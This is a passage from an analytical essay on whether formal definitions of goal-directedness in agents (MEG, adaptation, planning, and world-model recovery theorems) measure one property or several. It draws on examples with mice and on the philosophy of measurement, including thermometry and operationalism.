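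A failure rate that holds for every goal is still a demanding requirement for a real agent. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires good performance only on average over the questions. The regret on a question is the fraction of the best achievable chance of success that the agent loses. If one option succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w has a regret of 2w/3, so a regret of 0.1 means that it picks wrongly 15% of the time. When the options are nearly equal, a wrong choice adds almost no regret, so low regret is little evidence of what the agent knows.

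Nayebi's theorem therefore relies on the questions whose answers are far enough from even. If "far enough" means that the better option succeeds with probability at least 0.75, then for N attempts and an average regret of r, the average error is at most

1.73/√N + 1.5r

plus a term of order 1/N. The second part does not shrink as the goals get longer, whereas the bound of Richens and colleagues goes to zero for any δ below 1. This is the price of using an average, because an agent can do well overall and still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

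Nayebi also places the recovered model in Pearl's hierarchy. If taking an action amounts to an intervention, the model predicts what each action would do, so it belongs to the interventional layer. Even a perfect agent's answers do not in general determine what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, but the proof makes the result less impressive than it sounds. After its opening move, the best policy in the proof moves at random. Because there is no time limit, the agent eventually reaches the right square as often as the goal requires, perhaps without knowing it has achieved the goal. It only has to get the opening choice right, for which it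 needs the probability and some arithmetic.

Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed mattered, since moving at random would no longer be the best policy. It does fail if the goals concern the agent's observations instead of the hidden states. If every hidden state produces the same observation, an agent can be perfect at all such goals and know nothing about the world behind its observations.

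Nayebi takes the second approach and asks agents to bet on future observations. A mouse might have to bet on whether it will smell cheese after moving right twice. An agent with low average regret must usually make the better bet when the odds are clearly uneven, but its bets don't reveal the odds, because it bets "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, that have different probabilities but the same best bet in every case.

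The observer can avoid this problem by letting the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds. If the agent prefers the event to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% one, the probability lies between those two numbers. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give the probability to within 0.05.

The result that reveals most about the agent's internal structure concerns memory. Suppose a mouse smells cheese on the left or on the right, walks down a corridor with no smell, and must then turn. After one smell, turning left succeeds with probability 0.75 and turning right with probability 0.25. After the other smell, these probabilities are reversed. If the mouse is in the same internal state at the end of the corridor in both cases, it must turn left with the same probability in both, so its average chance of success is one half, a third below the achievable 0.75.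 A mouse with lower regret than that must be in different internal states in the two cases.

Nayebi also compares two agents that do almost perfectly on the same bets. If neither remembers more than the bets require, their memory states match exactly, one to one, apart from their labels, even if the agents have quite different designs. But this result only relates their memories to each other, and doesn't measure how goal-directed either agent is.

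### n log m bits

The theorems so far need an agent that accepts many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much one can learn from an agent with a single goal, in the form of a reward for each state that it tries to maximise over time. Their observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment and treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. In an environment with n states and m actions, this always provides exactly n log m bits of information. (Here n is a number of states and no longer the depth of a goal.)

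The proof is a counting argument. A policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in each state where they differ turns every environment in which the first is best into one in which the second is best. The swap preserves the volume of any set of environments, so each policy is best in an equal share of them. Ties have probability zero, so each policy is optimal with probability 1/mⁿ. Learning which one is optimal therefore gives log mⁿ = n log m bits.

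For 20 states and 5 actions, the size of environment that Richens and colleagues used, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment consists of 1,900 independent real numbers, so the policy gives very little information about most of them. The result is the same for every reward function except one that rewards all states equally, and for every common way of adding up rewards over time. However, it covers only policies that are exactly optimal, use no memory and never choose at random, in fully observable environments. The observer must also have no prior opinion about which action does what. An observer who already knows that "left" usually leads left will learn less.

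A table with n entries and m possible values per entry can hold at most n log m bits. So the theorem means that an optimal policy, written out as a table, holds as much information about the environment as a table of that size can. It doesn't imply that the agent contains anything besides the table. Harwood and colleagues accept this and make no claim about the form an internal model would take.

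Their result also applies to agents that care only about the next step, as long as the agent may start in any state. This is compatible with the finding that such agents reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because that finding concerns guaranteed limits on error, while theirs measures information. Suppose a mouse has two moves, and for each move the observer considers every probability of arriving on the right equally likely. Learning that "right" is the better move halves the set of possibilities, which is one bit of information, and raises the expected probability for that move from 1/2 to 2/3. But every value between 0 and 1 remains possible, so the observer can't guarantee any limit on the error.

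### Whether the agent uses the model

All these results depend on what counts as having a world model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term is surprisingly ambiguous, and even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense. They prove that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but state that this does not show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan.

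To find one transition probability with 50 attempts, the observer needs the agent's opening move for about 50 values of k. A look-up table with 50 entries can provide all of these, switching from "right" to "left" at k = 25. The observer can read off the probability from where the switch occurs, but nothing in the table represents it as a probability or calculates with it. Covering all 2,000 transitions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions would take a table of about 100,000 opening moves, which is much longer than a program that stored the probabilities and worked out its answers. This difference in length suggests combining the theorem with Altair's limit on description length, but none of these papers does so.

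The class of goals is also a weakness. Harwood and colleagues find it unnatural, and note that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Asking an agent to choose correctly between "at most 24 times out of 50" and "more than 24" is close to asking it for the probability. Richens and colleagues expect that success at other sets of simple tasks would also imply a world model, but leave identifying them to future work.

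Richens and colleagues recover the true environment, which an agent with false beliefs would not reveal. They also consider agents that are nearly optimal according to their own model, whether or not it is correct, and for these the same procedure recovers the agent's model. If the fixed-map mouse could accept such goals, its answers on the altered floor would still describe the old floor, and the observer would learn its mistaken beliefs. But the observer assumes that the mouse has a model and acts on it, which is what one would want to prove.

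Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose the pressure and temperature in a tank change together. To pursue goals in this tank, an agent needs to know how each action will change both. If somebody then holds the pressure fixed from outside, the agent also needs to know which of the two influences the other. Richens and colleagues take this as a hint that one could rank abilities by the causal knowledge they require, much as Pearl's hierarchy ranks questions. Such a ranking would be a real relation between two kinds of goal-directed behaviour, but it would compare only the least knowledge each requires and would not convert a score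 for one into a score for the other.

### The comparison with equipartition

The error in the bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does in the equipartition theorem, because both rely on averages over many independent trials approaching their expected values. The trials are coin tosses for equipartition and, for the mouse on the ice, the 50 attempts it is asked to consider.

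Over many tosses, the smoothed entropies of a coin all approach the same value per toss, so different measures of one distribution converge. In the theorem about agents, an observer's estimate approaches the true probability, but both numbers describe the environment, so this is not a convergence between measures of the agent. A closer parallel is the reconstruction of a lottery from its Rényi entropies, where someone who knows enough of the entropies can work out the probabilities. The questions with different values of k correspond to the entropies of different orders.

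The theorem still provides a weaker link. If n and δ are treated as a behavioural score, it sets a minimum standard for the model that an observer can extract. Even an excellent model does not guarantee a good score, because the agent may plan badly with it. None of these papers proves that one goal-directedness score equals or bounds another. The existing relations, such as the ranking shared by Xu and Rivera's G and the posterior of Orseau and colleagues, hold between scores that both depend on behaviour.

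An older theorem suggests where to look for more. As Harwood and colleagues recount it, the amount of information a controller has about a system limits how far it can lower the system's entropy in one step. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be heads up or tails up, and a machine may turn it over. If the machine can't see the coin, the entropy stays at 1 bit whatever the machine does. If it has a camera that reads the coin correctly 80% of the time, the camera provides 0.278 bits of information. The machine can then get heads up 80% of the time, which lowers the entropy to 0.722 bits, a reduction equal to the information from the camera.

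The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.278 bits, which is not a coincidence. Suppose someone sees only which way a mouse goes and guesses that the cheese is on that side. If the guess is right with probability q, then by Fano's inequality the remaining uncertainty about the cheese's position is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The position has an entropy of 1 bit, so the information the move carries about it is at least 1 bit minus the coin's entropy, which in this grid equals the mouse's MEG. The cheese can influence the move only through the mouse's internal state, and processing cannot add information, so that state must carry at least as many bits of information about the cheese as the mouse's MEG.

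This inequality holds for every policy in the grid, and is sometimes strict. The mouse that always succeeds when the cheese is on the left, and 60% of the time when it is on the right, also has a MEG of 0.278 bits, but its move carries 0.396 bits about the cheese's side. So a behavioural score can set a lower limit on the information inside the animal. For each of the four mice the limit is 1 bit, the amount needed to know which side the cheese is on. The planners use that bit to search a map, while the others use it to look up a row in a table.

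## Whether the definitions describe one property or several

MEG, adaptation and planning might be three properties, or one property that people detect in three ways. Their different inputs don't settle the question. A mercury thermometer responds to heat flowing into its bulb, while a radiation thermometer responds to the infrared light an object gives off, yet both measure temperature. Philosophers of measurement have asked what justifies saying that two instruments measure the same property, and we can ask the same about the definitions of goal-directedness.

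### When two instruments measure one thing

The physicist Percy Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, two different procedures never measure the same thing. He created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ones and had good reason to wonder what they measured. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are then two concepts and should have two names. He allowed a shared name if the methods give the same numbers wherever both apply, but only for convenience.

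Taken literally, this rule creates a new concept of length for every new ruler. According to *Operationism again*, Bertrand Russell objected in 1928 to absurd consequences of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) points out that the rule also makes it impossible for a method to be wrong, because each method automatically measures the concept it defines.

Yet people do discover that methods are wrong. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns in which glass thermometers melted. He used pieces of clay, which shrink in a fire, and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above red heat. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives Wedgwood's melting point for silver as 4,717°F. Most results from rival methods fell between about 1,700 and 2,200°F, and the modern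 value is 1,763°F. None of the rival methods was better established than Wedgwood's on its own, but they agreed with one another. The chemist John Daniell added that anyone who used silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red.

Chang concludes from such cases that a new method should agree with the old one where both work, and that it should fit whatever the concept already means in the new range. The philosopher Eran Tal similarly says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* that different instruments should give consistent results, and that the assumptions behind each should fit what scientists know about the quantity.

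Results can differ and still be consistent if someone can explain the difference. A radiation thermometer pointed at a polished steel pot of boiling water may show far less than 100°C, because polished metal gives off less infrared light than a dark surface at the same temperature. Physicists can calculate how much less and correct the reading, which then agrees with a mercury thermometer's. The same theory explains why both instruments work and why the radiation thermometer reads low here.

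MEG and the adaptation test don't measure the same quantity. Their results agree for a rock, which has zero MEG and fails the adaptation test, but disagree for the fixed-table mouse, which has the highest possible MEG and doesn't adapt. Neither result is an error, because the mouse behaves as a cheese-seeker would but doesn't change its behavior when the floor changes.

Shannon entropy and min-entropy fail this test too, since neither value for the bent coin is a mistaken measurement of its true uncertainty. So if the definitions of goal-directedness describe several properties, that alone doesn't make them worse than the entropies.

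### The jingle fallacy

Psychologists often have two measures with the same name but no theory as good as thermodynamics to connect them. In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike warned against what psychologists now call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Suppose two questionnaires are both meant to measure anxiety, but one has questions about a racing heart and the other about worries over money. A person could score high on the first and low on the second. In 1927 Truman Kelley described the opposite error, the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because their names do.

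Both mistakes are possible in research on goals. MEG and the capability-based score of Everitt and colleagues are both called "goal-directedness", but a mouse that always follows an unreliable nose can get the full score on one and a low score on the other. Xu and Rivera's G and the posterior of Orseau and colleagues have different names but can rank policies in the same order.

Psychologists test whether two questionnaires measure the same thing by giving both to the same people and checking whether the scores rise and fall together. They also check whether an experiment that changes one score changes the other. Tal's encyclopedia article calls this "construct validation", where a construct is a hypothesis that various kinds of behaviour go together.

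Whether the definitions appear to describe one property can depend on which systems a researcher tests. Among mammals, the species that plan best may also learn best and pursue food most reliably, so a researcher who studied only mammals might conclude that these abilities are a single property. Chess programs with fixed rules would be counterexamples, because they plan well but learn nothing. Even a strong correlation would not prove that the abilities are the same, since height and reading ability also rise together in children.

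### One property behind the evidence

Some people may still suspect that each definition imperfectly detects a single property. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as an amount of evidence, which suggests this view because evidence is usually evidence of something else, as a fever is evidence of an infection. They also say that MEG fits the intuitive idea of measuring how likely a policy's performance is to be an accident.

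The best argument for a single property is that the definitions agree on the clearest cases. A person making coffee passes nearly every test, and a rock passes almost none. Realists about measurement make the same kind of argument when they say that different methods often give similar results because they respond to the same facts.

But agreement on clear cases may come from how researchers choose their definitions. All liquid thermometers agree at 0 and 100°C because their makers calibrate them at those two points. They disagree in between. According to the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer shows 50, an alcohol one shows 44 and a water one shows 26. Similarly, researchers would reject a definition that counted rocks as goal-directed and people as not, so the definitions that survive were bound to agree about both.

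Someone who thinks the definitions describe one property can answer that thermometers improved. Chang describes a long process in which people used a rough sense of hot and cold to build crude instruments, used those to make the concept more precise, and then built better instruments. In the nineteenth century Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another, which didn't require knowing the true temperature. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the choice of glass could shift a mercury thermometer's reading by over 5°C when it was very hot, while changing the density of the air in an air thermometer made a difference of only about 0.3°C.

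One could compare definitions of goal-directedness by how much each score changes with choices that ought not to matter. By this measure, MEG does well when the units of utility change but badly when the outcomes are described in finer detail.

Early thermometers, however, nearly always agreed on which of two objects was hotter, even though they gave different numbers. The exception was water thermometers just above freezing. MEG and adaptation, by contrast, can rank two mice in opposite orders. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time and learns from changes to the floor has a lower MEG than the fixed-table mouse, which does not adapt. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, also doubts that questionnaires about subjective well-being can converge as thermometers did, partly because ethical judgments affect what they should measure.

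MacDermott and colleagues' talk of evidence doesn't require a hidden property either. Their evidence favours one kind of policy over another, and a policy is a pattern of behaviour. The fixed-table mouse has that pattern, so its high score is not a false positive. Someone who thinks the real property is planning can call it a false positive, just as a fever can occur without an infection. But on that view, only the structural definition defines goal-directedness, and a high MEG score is a symptom that planners share with well-made tables.

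### Several properties under one word

The example of the four mice is the best argument that the definitions describe several properties, because adaptation and planning vary independently among the mice while MEG stays the same.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue for a similar separation in biology, where they find that writers often conflate autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness. An organism is autonomous if it keeps rebuilding the parts and processes that sustain it. It is goal-directed if what it does tends to keep it alive. It is an agent if it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. Open-endedness is the further ability to change which futures are possible for it, beyond choosing among existing ones. López-Díaz and Gershenson order these conditions only partially and expect side cases,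 so they do not treat them as successive levels.

They also reject the idea that returning to a preferred state is enough for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all persist or recover in some sense. But a person chose the thermostat's target, while the cell's own organisation determines what counts as success for it. Neither MEG nor planning captures this distinction.

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected to Bridgman that a separate concept for every procedure would leave science with endless concepts and no simple account of anything. Splitting goal-directedness raises the same worry, since one could distinguish adapting within ten runs from adapting within a hundred, or planning two moves ahead from planning three. Hempel pictured a science as a network, with concepts as knots and laws as the threads between them. On this view, a concept is worth keeping if many laws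 connect it to other concepts, as they do for the entropies.

Adaptation and planning should be separate properties because people who confuse them make wrong predictions. The difference between ten runs and a hundred doesn't require separate properties, since it can remain a number within one definition. This leaves a few properties that one can report side by side, as social scientists do with concepts such as poverty, which the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt consider too many-sided for a single scale. One would then report that the fixed-map mouse has an MEG of 0.69 nats and that it plans but does not adapt.

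The view that the definitions describe several properties fits the evidence better than the view that they describe one. The properties can still be related, since a mouse that learns and plans may use the same map for both.

### Describing before explaining

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from mixing descriptions of what a system does with explanations of how it does it. Biologists have long had this problem. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) quote a recent review that found "no consensus on what 'goal-directedness' means in biology", and propose describing the phenomenon before asking what explains it.

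They give two reasons. People can't judge an explanation until they know what it should explain. And a definition that includes a mechanism may assume the answer to a question that experiments should settle. Birds may build nests by following simple rules, for example, or they may need memory and learning. If the definition counted only the second kind of building as goal-directed, ornithologists would have to know the mechanism before they could call the behaviour goal-directed. The biologist Ernst Mayr required a genetic programme for goal-directedness, but some birds inherit their songs and others learn them.

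Hill and colleagues describe goal-directedness in terms of mistakes. A goal-directed activity is one that can go well or badly, by happening too early, too late, too weakly or in the wrong place. Blood clotting is an example, because a clot should form when a blood vessel is injured, should stop the bleeding, and should not form otherwise. The blood detects injuries only indirectly. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen, which an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker. Because platelets respond to the marker, they can mistakenly start a clot when a fatty deposit in an artery exposes the same sequence, and the clot may then block the artery.

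Feeding also stops at a marker. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. It stops partly because its stomach is stretched. If eating affected nutrition only by filling the stomach, then by MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on intermediate goals, MEG would give no reason to prefer nutrition to a full stomach as the goal. Hill and colleagues do prefer nutrition, because an animal that fills its stomach with something indigestible has made a mistake.

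Applying their approach to the mice removes one of the disputes. MEG describes what a mouse does in one setting, and the adaptation test describes what it does across several. Planning is a possible explanation of either, competing with a fixed table and trial and error. Arguing over whether adaptation or planning is the true definition would be like arguing over whether nests are "really" structures for eggs or products of memory.

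But the approach depends on knowing what counts as a mistake. This is easy for blood clotting, because an animal whose blood fails to clot can bleed to death, and Hill and colleagues deliberately focus on survival goals. Survival can't be the standard for a program that has no need to keep itself going. Somebody has to decide whether the program's purpose is what its designers wanted, what its training rewarded or what its users ask for, and each choice makes different outputs count as mistakes.

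### A fit between model and system

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is only a fit between a model and a system, not an objective property. They cite Hill and colleagues in support, but Hill and colleagues are less sceptical and think the difference between correct and mistaken action is real and can be studied by experiment.

Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument starts from Dennett's account, which MacDermott and colleagues adopt. If people may ascribe a goal to a system because doing so helps them predict it, several ascriptions can be equally legitimate, as long as each predicts well in its own context. Anyone who claims to have measured the system's real goal is assuming a hidden essence that Dennett's account was supposed to make unnecessary.

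Rajcic and Søgaard add that one can always make a goal more specific. A tennis player may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it in less than a certain time. A formal measure needs an exact list of conditions, and they see no general way to decide which conditions belong on it.

An experimenter could resolve part of this problem by offering the player a choice between a slow match that she will almost certainly win and a quick one that she may lose. An observer can also be unsure which goal she has without doubting that she has one. Her shots are far from random on any of the three descriptions, and the observer could take the highest MEG over all of them. Some ambiguity will remain, because nobody can test every variation, and she may have no settled preference about most of them.

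Measurements also normally depend on a model. To measure a table's length, a physicist needs a model of how the measuring rod expands with heat, and a different model would give a different length from the same reading. We still call length objective because results from different instruments and models agree after the proper corrections. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right to ask for more than a good fit with one model, but model dependence doesn't show that this requirement is impossible to meet. MEG meets it for only some changes of model.

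Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to put systems into realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises, looking for features such as persistence. This could reveal a great deal about safety without anyone having to list goals in advance. But the original difficulty remains, because an observer has to decide what a system is persisting in. If a mouse tries the same door ten times, it might be trying to reach the cheese or just repeating a movement. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

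### A definition for each purpose

If measures are tools, the right one may depend on the purpose. Larroulet Philippi argues in *Valid for What?* that no measuring instrument is valid unconditionally, because different research purposes require different properties. A nurse checking for fever and a chemist calibrating a furnace need different thermometers. Similarly, MEG might suit people who want to predict behaviour in familiar conditions, the adaptation test might suit those who expect conditions to change, and a structural definition might suit those who look for goals inside a system.

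The entropies set a high standard for this view. Once an engineer specifies a coding task, a theorem shows which entropy gives the best achievable result.

The aim of prediction does not single out MEG as clearly. Suppose someone wants to store a mouse's moves over 1,000 runs in as few bits as possible and already knows where the cheese was each time. The mouse always succeeds when the cheese is on the left and succeeds 60% of the time when it is on the right. A code based on the cheese-seeking policy that fits best takes about 722 bits, 278 fewer than a code that treats the moves as coin flips. That saving is the mouse's MEG, 0.278 bits per run. But a code based on the mouse's actual habits takes only about 485 bits, so someone who just wants to predict this mouse would do better to use its record than a model of its goal. MEG is the right measure only for someone who has already decided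 to describe the mouse by a goal and a level of skill, and to compare that description with random choice.

Attributing goals is more useful when conditions change, because a record of old habits may no longer apply. Whether to define goal-directedness by adaptation or by planning depends on which changes the observer expects and how soon the mouse has to succeed. On the altered floor, the mice that learn end up with the cheese and the other two don't, so adaptation is the more useful property to know about. Suppose instead that the floor stays as it was, the mice can also walk straight ahead, and an experimenter puts the cheese there for the first time. The fixed-map mouse finds the new square on its map and goes to it at once. The table-rewriting mouse has no entry for this case and has to experiment, so planning predicts immediate success better than adaptation does.

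The search for goals inside a system is even vaguer. An auditor might want to know whether a recommendation system is trying to change its users' tastes, an example from MacDermott and colleagues. If the auditor only wants to detect such an influence, measuring MEG with the users' tastes as the target variable may be enough, without examining the system's internals. If the auditor wants to remove the goal, they also need to know where the system stores it and whether an edit there would change what the system does, which they can't learn from a high MEG.

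Knowing the purpose therefore makes it easier to rule out definitions than to choose one. To match the coding theorems, someone would have to specify the systems, the changes they may face and the penalty for a wrong prediction, and then prove that a particular score gives the lowest achievable penalty. Neither the adaptation test nor any structural definition comes with such a proof, and MEG has one only for observers who restrict themselves to its class of policies.
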